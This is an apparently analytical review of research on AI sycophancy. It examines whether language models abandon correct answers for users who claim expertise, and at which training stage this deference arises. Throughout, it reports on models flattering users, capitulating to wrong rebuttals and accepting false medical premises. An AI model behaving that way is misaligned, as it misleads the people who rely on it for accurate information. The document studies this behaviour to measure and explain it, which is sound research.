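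OpenAI did not establish how much the thumbs data contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment and listed changes to memory and data freshness alongside the new reward. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data, which would have isolated the data's effect. Its launch process did not test for sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's small trial with users went well, as one would expect if people liked the more agreeable model.

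Neither account mentions users who claimed expertise. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the message, so they cannot show deference to someone else's credential. OpenAI could still compare how users rated corrections when they had and had not stated a relevant profession, provided it controlled for whether the users were right.

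## Do trained models yield more to users who claim authority?

If preference labels teach models to yield to claimed experts, a trained model should yield to a self-described cardiologist more often than to a layperson who says the same thing. Experiments on this seem to conflict. In some, a user's credentials make almost no difference, while in others a physician's opinion leads the model to abandon correct answers. Part of the conflict comes from grouping experiments in which users claim expertise themselves with those in which they report an expert's opinion.

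### Users who describe their own expertise

*When Truth Is Overridden* reports the best-known negative result. The researchers gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. When the user wrote only "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the suggested answer 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then had the user also claim one of three levels of expertise. For example, a beginner might claim to be a novice in statistics who had just started exploring the topic, and an advanced user might claim to be a quantum computing researcher who regularly contributed to the field.

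In six of the seven models, agreement stayed the same or fell slightly when users claimed to be advanced rather than beginners. The paper's stated maximum of 4.4 points excludes a 7.2-point rise in Pythia, a base model.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* reports similar results for 14 newer models and about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. The user claimed to be an expert in the subject, an expert in another subject, or not an expert. Accuracy differed by at most 2 points between these three claims, whether the user's suggestion was right or wrong. Other wording changes had much larger effects. Writing "We think the answer is X", as if the user and the model already agreed, cut accuracy by 29 points when X was wrong.

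Medical conversations gave a different result. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 500 health questions with a false claim, which a physician checked. The user was presented as a board-certified physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. The false claim came with the question in half of the trials and after the model's first answer in the other half, where the researchers counted only cases in which that answer was correct. The table gives the flip rates.

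| Model | Layperson | Nurse | Medical student | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.4% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.8% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 20.8% |
| All five | 5.1% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

All five models yielded to physicians more often than to laypeople. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimate that the odds of a flip were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for medical students, and 1.23 times as high for nurses. This is the clearest evidence that a user's own credential can matter, because the experiment compared users with and without credentials while keeping the false claim the same.

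However, the models deferred more to medical students than to nurses overall, and two models deferred more to medical students than to physicians, so deference did not simply follow professional rank. The models may associate students with doctors, or something in the wording of the student's message may have made the difference.

Adding more signs of authority did not always make models yield more. When the user challenged an earlier answer, citing several invented sources lowered the flip rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. When the same kind of evidence came with the opening question, agreement with the false claim rose from 2.0% to 3.1%. In the two models whose written reasoning the researchers analysed, a larger share of that reasoning assessed the user and the evidence when the user was challenging an earlier answer than when the evidence came with the opening question.

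*PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) tested 22 models on 1,302 MMLU questions, with users who claimed expertise and confidently asserted a wrong answer. On medical questions, the user claimed to be a physician with years of clinical practice. GPT-4 chose the asserted answer on 80% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11% and GPT-5 on 4%.

These figures include questions where the model would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway. GPT-5 chose the asserted answer 47 times, but on 35 of those questions it had already picked that answer without the user's assertion. Only 7 of its 1,201 initially correct answers changed to the user's answer, a flip rate of 0.6%. The flip rate was about 74% for GPT-4, 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3% for GPT-4.1.

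Çelebi and colleagues did not test the same confident claim without the credential, so GPT-4 might have yielded just as often to a confident user who claimed no expertise. The missing comparison matters less for GPT-5. If only 0.6% of its correct answers flipped when the user claimed expertise, claiming expertise cannot have raised the flip rate by more than 0.6 percentage points.

### Users who cite an expert or a source

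Models respond much more consistently to rank when the expert is someone other than the user. *Who Endorsed It?* tested 11 models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, ending each prompt with a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". The endorsers had four levels of expertise in each field. Without an endorsement, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. A wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points when it came from a first-year medical student, 3 from a third-year student, 9 from a chief resident and 36 from a board-certified physician. A physician's correct endorsement raised its accuracy by 38 points.

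Some of the other results are harder to interpret. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the option letters instead of letting it write an answer, which left some models close to guessing. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 26% on the same medical questions without a hint, and a first-year student's wrong hint raised its score by 22 points. A wrong hint should not improve medical knowledge, so it must have changed how the model handled the format. The pattern is more convincing in models that did well without hints.

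*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* tested a similar hint on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, using medical questions they had answered correctly without a hint. A wrong hint from a physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama 3.1, 29% in Qwen3 and 34% in Gemma 2, while the same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Writing out its reasoning did not always keep a model from following the hint. On a question about a diabetic emergency, Gemma 2 correctly worked out that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

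In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six open models and GPT-5.4. After a model answered, the user suggested a new wrong option in one of three ways. In the neutral version, the user asked the model to consider the option. In the assertive version, the user began "I believe the correct answer is", and in the expert version, the user attributed the option to the attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more often in the assertive version than in the neutral one, and most often in the expert version, though the size of the increases varied. The researchers attribute this to the user's perceived expertise, but the user in the expert version only passes on someone else's opinion and claims no expertise.

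For each trivia question, Kumar and Chopra compared two prompts that gave the same wrong answer. One cited a "verified source", and in the other the user wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the rate of wrong answers in five of their eight models.

| Model | Verified source | Self-described expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
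| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap was smaller in the other three models. The self-described expert had 85% as much effect as the source in Qwen3.5 and 75% as much in OLMo 3.1, and the two had similar effects in OLMo 2. The source's flip rates were 45–88% in every model except Gemini.

The comparison changes the stated confidence as well as the speaker. "Verified" suggests that someone has checked the answer, while "pretty sure" admits some doubt, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* found that stated confidence was one of the strongest influences on models. There was also no user without a credential, so the right-hand column combines the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of the claimed expertise.

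The two cues change the models' internal activity in very similar ways. Kumar and Chopra represent the change each cue causes as a direction. In the open models they examined, the source and user directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Still, removing one direction usually affected its own cue more than the other. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 78 points and slightly raised agreement with a wrong user. In OLMo 3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by 37 points, about as much as removing the user direction did (34 points).

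In a second test, the prompt named the speaker and then quoted the claim. Without changing the text, Kumar and Chopra shifted the models' internal activity from the pattern for a source towards the pattern for a user. This closed 55–61% of the gap in agreement between the two cues in all three models they tested. They suggest that the models' response has a general part, which occurs with any endorsement, and a smaller part that depends on who made it, although their experiments do not isolate the general part.

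The result also weakens one explanation for why users' credentials had so little effect in *When Truth Is Overridden*. The paper concluded that models do not represent a user's expertise, partly because internal activity for beginners and advanced users had a cosine similarity of 0.90. Kumar and Chopra's directions were at least that similar and still affected behaviour differently. So a model may represent the user's credentials but make little use of them.

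### Testing the explanations

Some of the conflict disappears once the results are on the same scale, because the same effect can seem negligible in percentage points and large in odds. When the false claim came with the opening question, Ping and colleagues found that models agreed with 2.0% of laypeople and 2.9% of physicians. After adjustment, the odds of agreement were 1.83 times as high for physicians. Yet the gap is only 0.9 percentage points, which is within the 2-point range in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*.

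This does not explain the results of *When Truth Is Overridden*, where models agreed with users often enough for an effect of credentials to be visible. Qwen2.5 agreed with 43% of beginners' wrong answers and 40% of advanced users' wrong answers. If the odds of agreement had been 1.83 times as high for advanced users as for beginners, the second figure would have been 58%.

**First person or third person.** The same paper contains the best test of this explanation, because the researchers also rewrote the self-descriptions in the third person. For example, "As a Researcher in Quantum Computing" became "A researcher in quantum computing", and the belief was attributed to "they". The table shows how often the four instruction-trained models agreed with the wrong answer.

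| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

The third-person credential raised agreement by 6 to 11 points, but the first-person credential did not raise it. The remaining three models, which had no instruction training, showed no consistent rise with either credential. The paper emphasises that models agree more with "I" than with "they", but the difference is much larger for beginners than for experts. These models deferred more to a self-described beginner than to an expert whom the user cited, so the user's own credential had little room to raise agreement further.

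*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* reports a similar result with almost identical wording. "I am an expert in this area" made little difference compared with "I am not an expert", while "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with asking the question alone. If models discount first-person credentials because anyone can claim them, that is only partly rational, since a user's claim about what an expert said is just as unverified.

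A formal title can imply more than a description of skill. A board-certified physician has passed a recognised examination, while someone who "leads initiatives" may not have any qualification. The third-person results show that models can respond to descriptions without formal titles, but titles may still matter more when users describe themselves. Ping and colleagues used titles and found an effect, but their experiment also differed in subject, model size and the form of the answers, so it does not show that the title was responsible. Giving the same models both "I am a board-certified physician" and "I know a lot about medicine" would show whether the title makes a difference.

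Mismatches between users' credentials and the questions they asked cannot explain the negative results. *When Truth Is Overridden* inserted the subject of each question into the user's self-description. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, experts in the relevant area had about as little effect as experts in another one. If models gave real weight to a user's expertise, they should have responded differently to the two groups.

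**How sure the model was.** A model with no firm answer has more reason to accept someone else's. Guo and colleagues measured this by asking most of their models the same question 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each option's share of the answers. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that splits evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. On economics questions, models switched to the new wrong option 10% of the time when their entropy was 0 and 38% of the time when it was above 0. For medical diagnosis, the figures were 29% and 40%.

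On the economics questions, citing experts made Mistral and Qwen2.5 switch more even when they had always given the same answer. In GPT-5.4, it mainly changed how switching rose with this uncertainty, which is closer to what Bayes' rule recommends. However, an answer with an entropy of 0 may still be poorly supported, since a model can repeat the same mistake 100 times.

Çelebi and colleagues found a similar pattern across subjects. GPT-4 followed the false expert on 43% of elementary mathematics questions and 98% of questions about miscellaneous global facts. On 100 difficult science questions without answer options, GPT-5 adopted the false claim 14% of the time, compared with 4% on the multiple-choice test.

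Uncertainty can explain why some questions and models are more vulnerable, but not why users' credentials had so little effect in *When Truth Is Overridden*. Çelebi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models in that experiment, answered only 62% of their MMLU questions correctly. It must have been unsure about many of them, yet the credential did not make it yield more.

The difference between claiming and citing expertise is the best supported of these explanations. It doesn't always hold, because the physicians in Ping and colleagues' experiment spoke for themselves and still influenced the model. Their influence, in percentage points, was greatest when they contradicted an answer the model had already given, a situation neither of the two negative studies included.

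### Where the leading models stand

The leading commercial models in these tests rarely gave in to self-described experts. Claiming to be a domain expert did not make GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to give the user's wrong answer, and made almost no difference to Grok 4.20. However, GPT-5.4 and Grok were more likely to give the wrong answer when the user attributed it to a "verified source". The tests used only short trivia questions, and Ping and colleagues, who found the clearest effect of users' credentials, tested only models with downloadable weights.

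The Pander Score, from Botas and colleagues, covers a newer set of models and measures how far an answer follows the user's apparent belief, whether or not the user claims expertise. The researchers chose 349 debatable or factual propositions, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious, and generated 32 prompts about each. Language models then judged how strongly the user seemed to believe the proposition (v) and how strongly the answer supported it (c), both as probabilities. For each proposition, the researchers fitted

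ln(c / (1 − c)) = a + b · ln(v / (1 − v))

The score is the average slope b multiplied by 100. At a score of 20, an answer that started at 50% would move to about 61% if the user's apparent belief went from 50% to 90%. At a score of 0, the answer would not move.

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored +1 in ordinary conversation, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Muse Spark 1.1 scored +5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each scored +7, Grok 4.6 scored +14, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored +16 and GLM-5.2 scored +28. Several of the models' developers have since released newer models.

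All 18 models in the full test scored higher when the user took the claim for granted and assigned a task based on it. The researchers kept only tasks where it clearly mattered whether the claim was true. Claude Fable 5 rose to +19, GPT-5.6 Sol to +18, Grok 4.6 to +34, Gemini 3.7 Flash to +65 and GLM-5.2 to +70. For example, a model that would correct the cardiologist if he asked whether ibuprofen was safe might still write the dosing plan he requests.

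The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Botas and colleagues used two models to write the prompts, and every tested model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The researchers deliberately kept new evidence out of the prompts and did not vary users' credentials. If a model scores low, any deference it shows to experts is unlikely to come from a general tendency to agree with users, but it could ignore most users' opinions and still defer to those who say they are doctors.

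### What a credential gap reveals about the labels

The models in Ping and colleagues' experiment yielded more to physicians than to laypeople, but this does not show that preference labels caused the difference, since other parts of their training could also have taught them to trust doctors. Guo and colleagues attribute switching at an entropy of 0 to sycophancy learned in alignment training, but they tested only models that had already had this training. They acknowledge that isolating the training's effect would require a comparison with base models.

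Finding no gap between claimed experts and laypeople also does not show that the labels were neutral. A developer may have used labels that favoured claimed experts and then trained the model against sycophancy in general. If the model then yielded to 0.1% of laypeople and 0.3% of claimed experts, the odds of yielding would still be three times as high for the experts, but a test with 1,000 questions would probably miss the difference.

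Comparing the same model before and after training comes closer to isolating the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines successive stages, but its expert is a professor whom the user cites, not the user. Çelebi and colleagues compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after all their assistant training. Both followed false experts less afterwards. The comparison had no version that left out the credential, so the result could mean that the models became less deferential to experts in particular or harder to sway in general.

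## At which stage of training does the deference arise?

Researchers disagree about whether the deference arises in pretraining or in later tuning. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues described invented users with stated opinions to models, then asked the models for their own. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that they found large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy* also reports that Gupta and colleagues (2026) inserted cues into prompts for base and instruction-trained models from five families, and concluded that base models "barely cave" and that alignment tuning creates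 the susceptibility.

Alignment tuning usually includes SFT as well as preference optimisation, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot show whether preference labels contributed to a change. Some developers of open models release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage. Three studies from 2026 use these checkpoints to follow the same model through its training.

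### A strong push or a weakly held answer

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* covers 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 is built on the Llama 3.1 base model. Only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have checkpoints from after SFT and after DPO. For the others, the researchers could compare only the base model and the finished one.

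They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability that the model gave each option. If a is the model's own answer and x is the suggested one, the model's lead is ln(p(a)/p(x)), and

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts its preference toward that answer by at least as much as it originally favored its own. The flip rate therefore depends on both how much weight the model gives the suggestion and how firmly it held its original answer.

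Suppose a base model favours the correct answer about ibuprofen by 2 in log-odds, a trained assistant favours it by 8, and a user's incorrect claim reduces each lead by 3. The base model goes from odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to almost 3 to 1 against it. The assistant goes from about 3,000 to 1 in favour to about 150 to 1, so it still answers correctly. The claim carries the same weight in both models, multiplying the odds of the wrong answer by about 20, but only the base model switches to the wrong answer.

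The experiment found much the same thing. Without a suggestion, the top answer's typical lead over the next-best option was about 2 to 20 times as large in the trained models as in their base models, though accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When a suggestion came before the question, trained models followed it less often than their base models did, even though it shifted them toward the suggested answer at least as much. This firmness would also make them harder to correct when they were wrong and the user was right.

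This explains part of the older disagreement, because counting changed answers can lead to a different conclusion from measuring how much weight a suggestion carries. It does not obviously explain Gupta and colleagues' result. The paper treats that result as one about flip rates, but in the paper's own single-message tests the base models flipped more than the trained ones. The two studies may have used different kinds of cue or prompt.

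### Base models already trust some sources more

Every base model in the study already responded more to some sources than to others. For example, a professor who specialised in the topic shifted the answer more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers picked ten comparisons of this kind and checked them in five pairs of base and finished models on four question sets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same source had more influence both before and after the later training.

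That is strong evidence that models learn to rank sources during pretraining, before any developer applies preference labels. It is weaker evidence about credentials, because several of the ten comparisons concern wording, such as whether a stranger "said" or "insisted" something. None compares the professor with an ordinary stranger who says the same thing, the comparison that would come closest to isolating the effect of a credential.

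The differences between sources were also small in the base models. Mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") made a model more likely to choose it. The unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a mention, while the professor raised the log-odds by roughly one unit more. In the finished versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor's advantage over a mention was two to four units. In Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, it stayed close to that in their shared base model.

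A push in log-odds is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so we can use Bayes' rule to check roughly whether these amounts are reasonable. Leaving aside the effect of the mention itself, the professor's word multiplied the odds by about 2.7 in the base models and by 7 to 55 in the three assistants that responded most. If a question has four options and the professor's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, a factor of 2.7 would be appropriate for a professor who is right 48% of the time, and factors of 7 to 55 for one who is right about 71–95% of the time. The base models may have trusted the professor too little, and some of the later increase could be an improvement.

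The same defence is weaker for users. In those three assistants, an answer also gained two to four units over a bare mention when a user wrote only "I think the answer is B", which gives no reason to expect 71–95% accuracy.

The relative influence of users and experts also depended on model size. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, the user's opinion pushed the answer 0.75 units further than the professor's, but in the 70-billion-parameter version the difference was only 0.13. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the user had a 0.5-unit advantage at 7 billion parameters, and the professor had a 0.5-unit advantage at 72 billion. Larger models therefore learned to give the expert relatively more weight from pretraining alone. Distrust of the unreliable stranger appeared only in models trained further after pretraining. In Qwen2.5 assistants with 14 billion parameters or more, the stranger's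 endorsement pushed the answer about four units less than a bare mention did.

### Backing down in conversation

The results were very different when the user spoke after the model had answered. The researchers replied to each answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no alternative. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter after this reply, which left three base models to compare. The researchers sorted each model's correct answers into five equal groups by firmness.

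The three base models mostly kept their answers. On MMLU, they gave up close to none of their firmest answers and at most 20% in every other group, except for the two least firm groups of the Qwen2.5 base model. The finished models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and 6–52% of their firmest ones. On one of the four question sets, the base models backed down more than the finished models. Its questions had only two options, so rejecting one answer implied the other.

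SFT was enough to produce deference. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint backed down more than any later one, and DPO reduced the deference. In OLMo 2, deference increased during SFT, DPO and the final stage. DPO had opposite effects in the two models, so it is hard to attribute the deference to preference optimisation itself.

Suggesting a wrong answer had a much larger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, trained models followed it on 12–52% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61–100%. OLMo 2 switched from all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. The Llama 3.1 base model also switched after this kind of reply, about half the time however firm its answer was. Among the assistants, Qwen2.5 behaved most as if it were weighing evidence, switching on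 nearly all of its least firm answers and about a quarter of its firmest.

Base models have no training in the chat format, so the format itself could have distorted these comparisons. The researchers therefore ran the tests that placed the claim before the question both with and without the chat format. The format neither created nor removed the effect of a suggestion, but it could change whose suggestion had the most influence. In the OLMo 2 base model, the user had more influence than the professor until the researchers added the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" to the prompt, which reversed the order.

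### Three pipelines and three tests

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure how much sycophancy each training stage adds in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. SycEval rebuts a model's answers on mathematics and medicine and counts how often a correct answer becomes incorrect. On the opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, a neutral model would agree with the user half the time. The advice test is ELEPHANT, from Cheng and colleagues. The table gives the scores as percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. SmolLM3's preference optimisation used APO, a relative of DPO.

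| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
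| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

In every row, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

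The 92% figure compares score levels, not increases, so it can understate a late contribution. For Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the DPO checkpoint, and 7.2 of those points, or 36%, came from DPO. On the philosophy questions in that test, agreement rose by only 1.3 points during SFT and by 13.2 during DPO. However, DPO's overall contribution for Tülu 3 was the largest from preference optimisation in the table, and the general conclusion still holds.

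The average rebuttal scores fell during SFT entirely because of mathematics, where the share of correct answers that the models gave up was 27 to 30 points lower than in the base models. On medical questions, which matter for the cardiologist, that share rose from 66% to 86% in SmolLM3 and from 61% to 80% in Tülu 3. The rise in OLMo 3, from 84% to 87%, was within the margin of error. Preference optimisation then lowered the medical share in all three models, by 2.5 to 9.7 points, so for corrections about medicine it looks more like a partial remedy for deference than a cause.

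When people described to OLMo 3 a conflict in which a forum had judged them to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of answers that validated them from 74% to 88% but lowered the share that accepted their framing of the situation from 88% to 71%. The advice score in the table includes the validation figure but not the framing figure, although accepting a false premise is closer to what the cardiologist's assistant might do.

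Yang and colleagues also tried to trace the behaviour to the training data. They found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers on the opinion test, then measured how strongly each training example produced it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average in SmolLM3, SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT, which the researchers take as a sign that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy.

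This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring datasets included word problems about a farmer weighing his cows and a father taking his children to the pool, which have little to do with deference. The measure may therefore reflect a friendly style or the presence of named people. Counting examples also assumes that each has the same effect in both stages, and direct evidence contradicts this.

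### The same method with opposite results

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They found that capitulation more than doubled in OLMo 3 during DPO. They tested models on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 17 ways. Eleven of the objections, such as "Are you sure?", named no alternative, and the other six named a wrong option.

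The next table shows their results beside the rebuttal scores from Yang and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers that the model abandoned.

| Model | Kind of objection | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | No alternative named | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| OLMo 3 | Wrong option named | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| OLMo 3 | SycEval rebuttals | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Tülu 3 | No alternative named | 11.4 | 7.0 |
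| Tülu 3 | Wrong option named | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3 | SycEval rebuttals | 50.9 | 45.1 |

The studies mostly agree when compared on the same models and similar objections. Capitulation fell during DPO in Tülu 3 on every measure, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports the same. In OLMo 3, it rose sharply only when the objection named no alternative. When the objection named a wrong option, the SFT checkpoint already capitulated 97.5% of the time, so the rate could hardly rise. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, which is probably why Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points.

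Blank and colleagues did not test base models, so their results show what DPO added to SFT but not at which stage the behaviour began. SycEval's high scores for base models are compatible with the reluctance of base models to back down under a bare challenge, because SycEval's rebuttals name a wrong answer and half of them come before the question, where base models readily follow suggestions.

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 differed in their preference pairs. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers used Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, to write every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to write every rejected one. This method, called delta learning, is based on the assumption that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers. Qwen3-32B also backed down more often when an objection included no alternative, 13.6% of the time compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B.

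When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone, capitulation rose to more than a third. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. They then used the same two Qwen3 models to generate new answer pairs for Tülu 3's prompts. Training Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on these pairs raised capitulation from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas the official pairs had lowered it to 7.0%. Both runs started from the same model and used the same prompts, so the source of the answers made the difference.

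Further SFT on the preferred answers in OLMo 3's preference data raised capitulation to only 21.3%, while DPO, which also trained the model away from the rejected answers, raised it to 31.6%. Six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO. The number of examples in a training stage is therefore a poor guide to that stage's influence.

In each of 15 pairs of models, one model wrote the preferred answers and the other wrote the rejected ones. The ratio of their capitulation rates predicted the student's rate fairly well, with an R² of 0.76. Part of this could reflect ability, because the models that backed down more were often the larger and better ones. In OLMo 2, though, the 7-billion-parameter version backed down more than the 32-billion-parameter version. Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the student's rate to 17.9%, and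 preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%, as one would expect if the capitulation itself passed to the student. But Qwen3-14B backed down slightly less than Qwen3-4B, and preferring the 14B model's answers still raised the student's rate to 24.5%, so something else about stronger models must have contributed.

### What the pairs seemed to reward

OLMo 3's preference data contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. Blank and colleagues found 11 examples, out of about 260,000, in which a user corrected a fact, and none rewarded the model for abandoning a correct answer. They also could not find a small group of pairs that was responsible. Removing the 60,000 pairs whose internal pattern most resembled the change in behaviour did not reduce capitulation.

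They also used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the user's position. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false position, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward about 2.1 lower for the endorsing answer, since ln(10.6/89.4) ≈ −2.1. In the human labels of HH-RLHF, the endorsing answer's reward was about 0.32 higher.

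A developer who checked these pairs would have found that the labels strongly discouraged agreement with false claims, yet the model trained on them became more likely to give up a correct answer. The theorems from Shapira and colleagues describe how rewards change answers to a given prompt, so they don't guarantee that a model trained to reject false premises in opening messages will also keep a correct answer when a user objects later in the conversation.

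Capitulation can therefore increase without any judge preferring answers that capitulate. The same could be true of deference to credentials. If the model that wrote the preferred answers deferred more to doctors than the model that wrote the rejected ones, a student model might learn to defer more to doctors from pairs that never mention one. This is speculation, because Blank and colleagues did not vary the user's expertise, but their method could test it.

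### Results for users who claim expertise

None of the three studies reports how the effect of a user's own credential changes between training stages. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the only user who describes their own ability admits to being wrong almost every time. In the study by Blank and colleagues, the user sometimes cites an expert when objecting but never claims to be one.

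Yang and colleagues came closest to answering this question. SycEval has four levels of rebuttal. At the "ethos" level, the user writes, "As an expert in this field, I believe the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. At the simplest level, the user makes nearly the same objection without claiming expertise. Comparing models' responses to these two levels at each checkpoint would show whether SFT or preference optimisation made them more responsive to the claim of expertise.

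The published scores combine all four levels, though, so they might not show such a change. Tülu 3's overall rate fell by 5.8 points during DPO. It could have fallen by about the same amount at every level, or fallen by 10 points at three levels and risen by 7 for self-described experts. Yang and colleagues presumably have the separate results, so they could answer this question without training another model.

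Their opinion test offers a hint. It includes questions about natural language processing, the field that studies language models. In the example Yang and colleagues print, the user introduces himself as a researcher in that field before giving his view. The table shows how often the models sided with the user on these questions.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final model |
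|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66.7% | 84.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 73.9% | 90.3% | 94.9% | 95.3% |

If the other users in the set have similar backgrounds, most of the agreement with these researchers came from stages other than preference optimisation, which added at most 4.6 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. However, every version of the questions includes the user's profession, so the models may have been responding only to the opinion. The questions are also debated within the field, and siding with a researcher on them is easier to defend than accepting a false claim about ibuprofen.

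### Preference pairs without human raters

All three pipelines that Yang and colleagues studied appear to have relied on AI models for their preference pairs. Apart from the Qwen3 pairs, OLMo 3's data consisted of about 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. According to Blank and colleagues, a GPT judge selected answers from a pool of models for Tülu 3. SmolLM3 used Tülu 3's preference mixture, and the name of one part of its data suggests that the same two Qwen3 models wrote the answers. None of these descriptions mentions human raters.

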